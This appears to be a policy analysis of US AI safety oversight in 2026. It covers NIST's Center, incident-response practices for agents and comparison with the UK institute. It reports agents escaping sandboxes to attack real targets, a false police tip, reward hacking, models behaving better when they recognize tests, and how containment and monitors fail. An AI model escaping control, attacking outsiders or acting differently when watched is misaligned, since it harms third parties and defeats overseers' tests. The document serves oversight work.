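A model that mistakes a real situation for a test may behave recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake, as Anthropic's models did. If a model correctly recognizes a test, it may behave better than it would elsewhere, and the test will then understate the risk.

The second problem can make a model appear to have improved when its behavior hasn't changed. To use invented numbers, suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in 1% of the runs in which it states that it is being tested, and in 5% of the others.

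| | Runs in which the model recognizes the test | Overall rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6% |
| New version | 90% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% |

The measured misconduct rate fell by almost half only because the new version recognizes tests more often. In each kind of run, it behaves exactly like the old one. If real users' tasks don't look like tests, users would see a rate closer to 5% from both versions.

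Evaluators should therefore report the two rates separately. Even that isn't enough, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. The runs in which it does mention it may also be the least realistic ones, and could differ in other ways that affect its behavior. A better method is to take one scenario, randomly add or remove clues that it is artificial (such as an obviously invented company name), and compare how the model behaves. Because the clues are assigned at random, a consistent difference in behavior must come from them.

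Testers can also make tests harder for a model to recognize by building them from records of real work. Developers can look inside the model for signs that it has recognized a test that don't appear in its text, but outsiders would need extensive access to the model's internals to do the same.

Realism conflicts with containment, because a sandbox with no internet, no real correspondents and a long list of forbidden actions is easy to recognize as a test. For a model that can hack, containment should come first, because evaluators can correct a misleading score later but can't undo an attack on a hospital. They can recover some realism by copying websites and email traffic into the sandbox, which takes time and money.

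The Center's survey on monitoring, AI 800-4, mentioned models that detect when they are being evaluated, but nothing on NIST's list of recent AI work describes how to measure or reduce the effect.

### The key practices of October 2026

NIST had begun work on AI incidents before the summer. On May 14 it held a workshop for more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the event to the Action Plan. The workshop covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. Early NIST slides had listed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, as one kind of malfunction. But one of NIST's first two planned projects was about responding to attacks on AI, whereas the summer's incidents were attacks by AI.

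Pressure from Congress grew in the autumn, when Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged federal agencies to test models more rigorously for security threats and the ability to escape a sandbox (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, October 14). On October 16, the Center, the NSA and CISA released ten voluntary practices for companies and evaluators whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*).

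#### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. The definition does not require harm to an outsider.

"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, so the Center's hijacking tests on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 measured a different danger. Anthropic's break-ins seem to fit the definition, because the models were told to hack only simulated targets. The agencies also include cases in which an agent exploits a misconfiguration that a person introduced, so a developer can't exclude an event by blaming the engineer who set up the test.

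The definition also covers unauthorized payments, messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment, as well as hacking. The separate term "near-miss" covers events that could foreseeably have become incidents. An agent's attempt to attack a stranger's server would probably count as a near-miss if a firewall blocked it. Near-misses should be much more common than break-ins, so a company that records them carefully could learn a lot about how its model behaves before anyone gets hurt.

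#### The five stages

The practices fall into five stages. The last column, which is not from the agencies, matches each stage with a failure from 2026.

| Stage | Practices | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get the organization and its staff ready to respond | Sandboxes with an unintended route to the internet |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors | Escapes that nobody noticed, and the gaps METR found at OpenAI |
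| Respond | Collect and analyze evidence; stop the undesired activity | Agents that carried on after signs that their targets were real |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Running the next test in the same faulty sandbox |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; inform the public | Victims who learn of an incident months later |

The last failure happened in Philadelphia in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports in October.

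The advice on technical controls is the most relevant to the break-ins. Suppose an evaluator builds a simulated company network for a hacking test, and an engineer accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. Under the practices, several other things would still have to go wrong before the agent could harm anyone:

1. The agent's written instructions state which targets are in scope and which are off limits.
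2. Its traffic can go only to a short list of approved addresses, and has to pass through a gateway that the evaluator monitors.
3. It has access only to the tools and data the task requires.
4. Before the test, people have tried to break the controls themselves, on the assumption that the agent will find any weakness.
5. If the agent does something unexpected, the evaluator can quickly cut it off.
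6. The machines are for a single use, so the agent can't leave notes or programs behind for a later run.

Layers matter because companies run so many tests. If one run in 1,000 has a serious configuration error, a company that does 100,000 runs will have about 100 of them. A second layer that independently fails one time in 100 would reduce the expected number of escapes to one. In practice the layers aren't fully independent, since one carelessly written template can disable several at once.

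The agencies also want companies to prepare for failure by running drills, deciding how to grade the severity of incidents and giving outsiders a way to report them. Johnson reports that they want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to know the risks beforehand.

#### Who watches the agents

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they were testing, because there was so much data. Johnson presents the new guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone, but the sentence quoted in support is about red-teaming the controls. The agencies recommend that people and AI systems do this together, and that AI red-teaming be limited to cases where an agent that went out of bounds couldn't harm a critical system.

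The practices also encourage companies to work with independent outside auditors. Critics had complained that OpenAI and Anthropic depended too heavily on a few little-known groups such as METR and Redwood, and asked why the companies didn't use established cybersecurity firms. A developer with a model like Mythos 5 needs both kinds of auditor, because a cybersecurity firm should be good at finding an open connection in a sandbox, while a group that studies AI agents is more likely to know how a model might deceive its monitor.

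#### What the practices leave undone

The agencies published the practices about three months after the first incidents, which is quick for NIST, but the speed left a gap. They ask each organization to grade incidents by severity but leave severity scores for future work. Until companies share a scale, one may call an event minor that another would call serious, and nobody can usefully add up their reports.

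Notifying the government and informing the public are also voluntary. Public reports would still improve on the White House's August framework, which had no process for them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, had already argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would apply even if nothing had gone wrong, which makes it stricter in that respect than the agencies' request for a fresh check of containment after an incident. OpenAI calls a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, an aspiration for now.

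A company could follow all ten practices and still have a model that attacks third parties whenever it escapes containment. Good containment limits the damage from misbehavior, but it doesn't measure how often the model would misbehave once customers connect it to their email and bank accounts.

### The Center and the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute does measure conduct, and it publishes more of what it finds about American models.

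| | The Center | The British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much |
| Staff | About a tenth of the British number, according to the trade association SIIA | About ten times the Center's |
| Publications on American models | Scores in comparisons with Chinese models; no full pre-release report since 2024 | Findings in developers' own documentation, and a public investigation of its July incident |
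| Tests of conduct | A review of cheating in its old test logs | Controlled replays of a real attack, with different models and instructions |

SIIA made the staffing comparison while supporting a bill to strengthen the Center, so the ratio is only a rough guide. The Center also relies on specialists from the NSA, the Department of Energy and other agencies, who don't appear in its budget.

The gap between the two institutes is smaller in methods. Both have published statistical approaches to test scores, and they assessed Kimi K3 together. The Center's study of cheating also covered conduct in a narrow sense, but the Center did it to correct the scores, not to predict how the agents would treat people outside the test.

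The replays went further because they changed one feature of the situation at a time. When the institute told the model that its target was real and the attack rate didn't fall, it had evidence against the most comfortable explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt. (A model that disbelieved the message would also have kept attacking.)

The British institute had far more money than the Center and still let a model reach a real software project, so funding doesn't ensure containment. Since its 2025 work on cheating, the Center had limited agents in its cyber tests to approved websites, originally to stop them from looking up answers. The Center has disclosed no comparable incident.

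The Center's official duties may partly explain why it has done less on conduct. NIST's list of those duties includes looking for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems but not in American ones. But the summer's incidents made AI acting outside human control one of the "demonstrable risks" that the Center is supposed to focus on, so it could now study conduct without any change to its duties.

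### How far NIST's public work meets the needs

| Need | NIST's public output by early December 2026 | Does it meet the need? | What non-public work might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Agreements with five companies for tests before and after release | Partly | The full agreements may cover internal models |
| Containment | The October key practices | Yes, as guidance | Checks on whether companies follow it |
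| Models that recognize tests | A mention of the problem in AI 800-4 | No | Methods the Center uses in its own tests |
| Tests of conduct | The review of cheating, and a definition of control incidents | Partly | Tests of unreleased American models |
| Expert staff | No public plan that has filled the gap | No | Specialists on loan from security agencies |
| Results others can check | Detailed methods, and reports on Chinese models | Partly | Little, because secrecy is the problem |

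Early access rates only "partly" because no public document commits a company to show the Center a model it never plans to release. The review under the June executive order has the same limit. A company could use a powerful model for months to write its code and train newer models without triggering either early access or the review.

Tests of conduct would be expensive to do well. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks its rules in fewer than one run in 10,000, the Center would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. At $100 a run, that would cost $3 million, nearly a third of its annual budget, for one model and one kind of task. Starting each run when the agent has an opportunity and a reason to break the rules, instead of having it do hours of ordinary work first, would cut the cost considerably but also make the run look more like a test.

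Checking a company's monitoring takes relatively few people. The METR and Redwood exercise used two people for three weeks. Repeating it four times a year at each of the five companies with agreements would take 120 person-weeks, or between two and three full-time employees, plus time for preparation and writing up. Even the Center could afford to pay them. Finding them would be harder, because few people have the skills and AI companies pay much more.

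A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the three officials' move to the White House. According to Reuters, they will report to Kratsios and Cairncross, the White House officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the Center about six months earlier. The Center's findings may reach decision-makers sooner if the three keep working on tests, but if they spend their time on policy, a small unit loses three of its most senior people.

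### Is this NIST's job?

A defender of NIST could reply that much of this list is someone else's job. NIST is a measurement laboratory that writes voluntary standards, while the NSA already has the hackers and the secrecy that such tests require. And if NIST became known for getting models banned, companies might stop sharing the information it needs to write good standards.

This argument is strong for tests of dangerous capabilities. Nobody should publish the questions that reveal whether a model can help build a chemical weapon, and a physicist at NIST is unlikely to judge a cyberattack better than an NSA officer. ABC News cites a counterexample, the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and also sets safety standards. But that agency can compel carmakers to comply, while the Center relies on developers to cooperate.

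The Center's own list of duties also weakens this reply, because it puts the Center in charge of unclassified tests for national security risks. Some of those tests don't need secrecy. For example, evaluators can test whether an agent stays within its instructions by giving it a harmless task at an invented bank and a rule that gets in the way. They would have to withhold the exact scenario to keep it useful for testing later models, but they could publish the method and results without helping an attacker much.

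Moving the work to the NSA wouldn't fill the gap by itself, since the classified tests under the June order measure models' hacking ability, not their conduct. Guidance on containment has to be public because the engineers who build sandboxes at small companies and universities mostly lack security clearances. Tests also give different results when models recognize them, and it is a measurement laboratory's job to work out how large that error is and how to correct for it.
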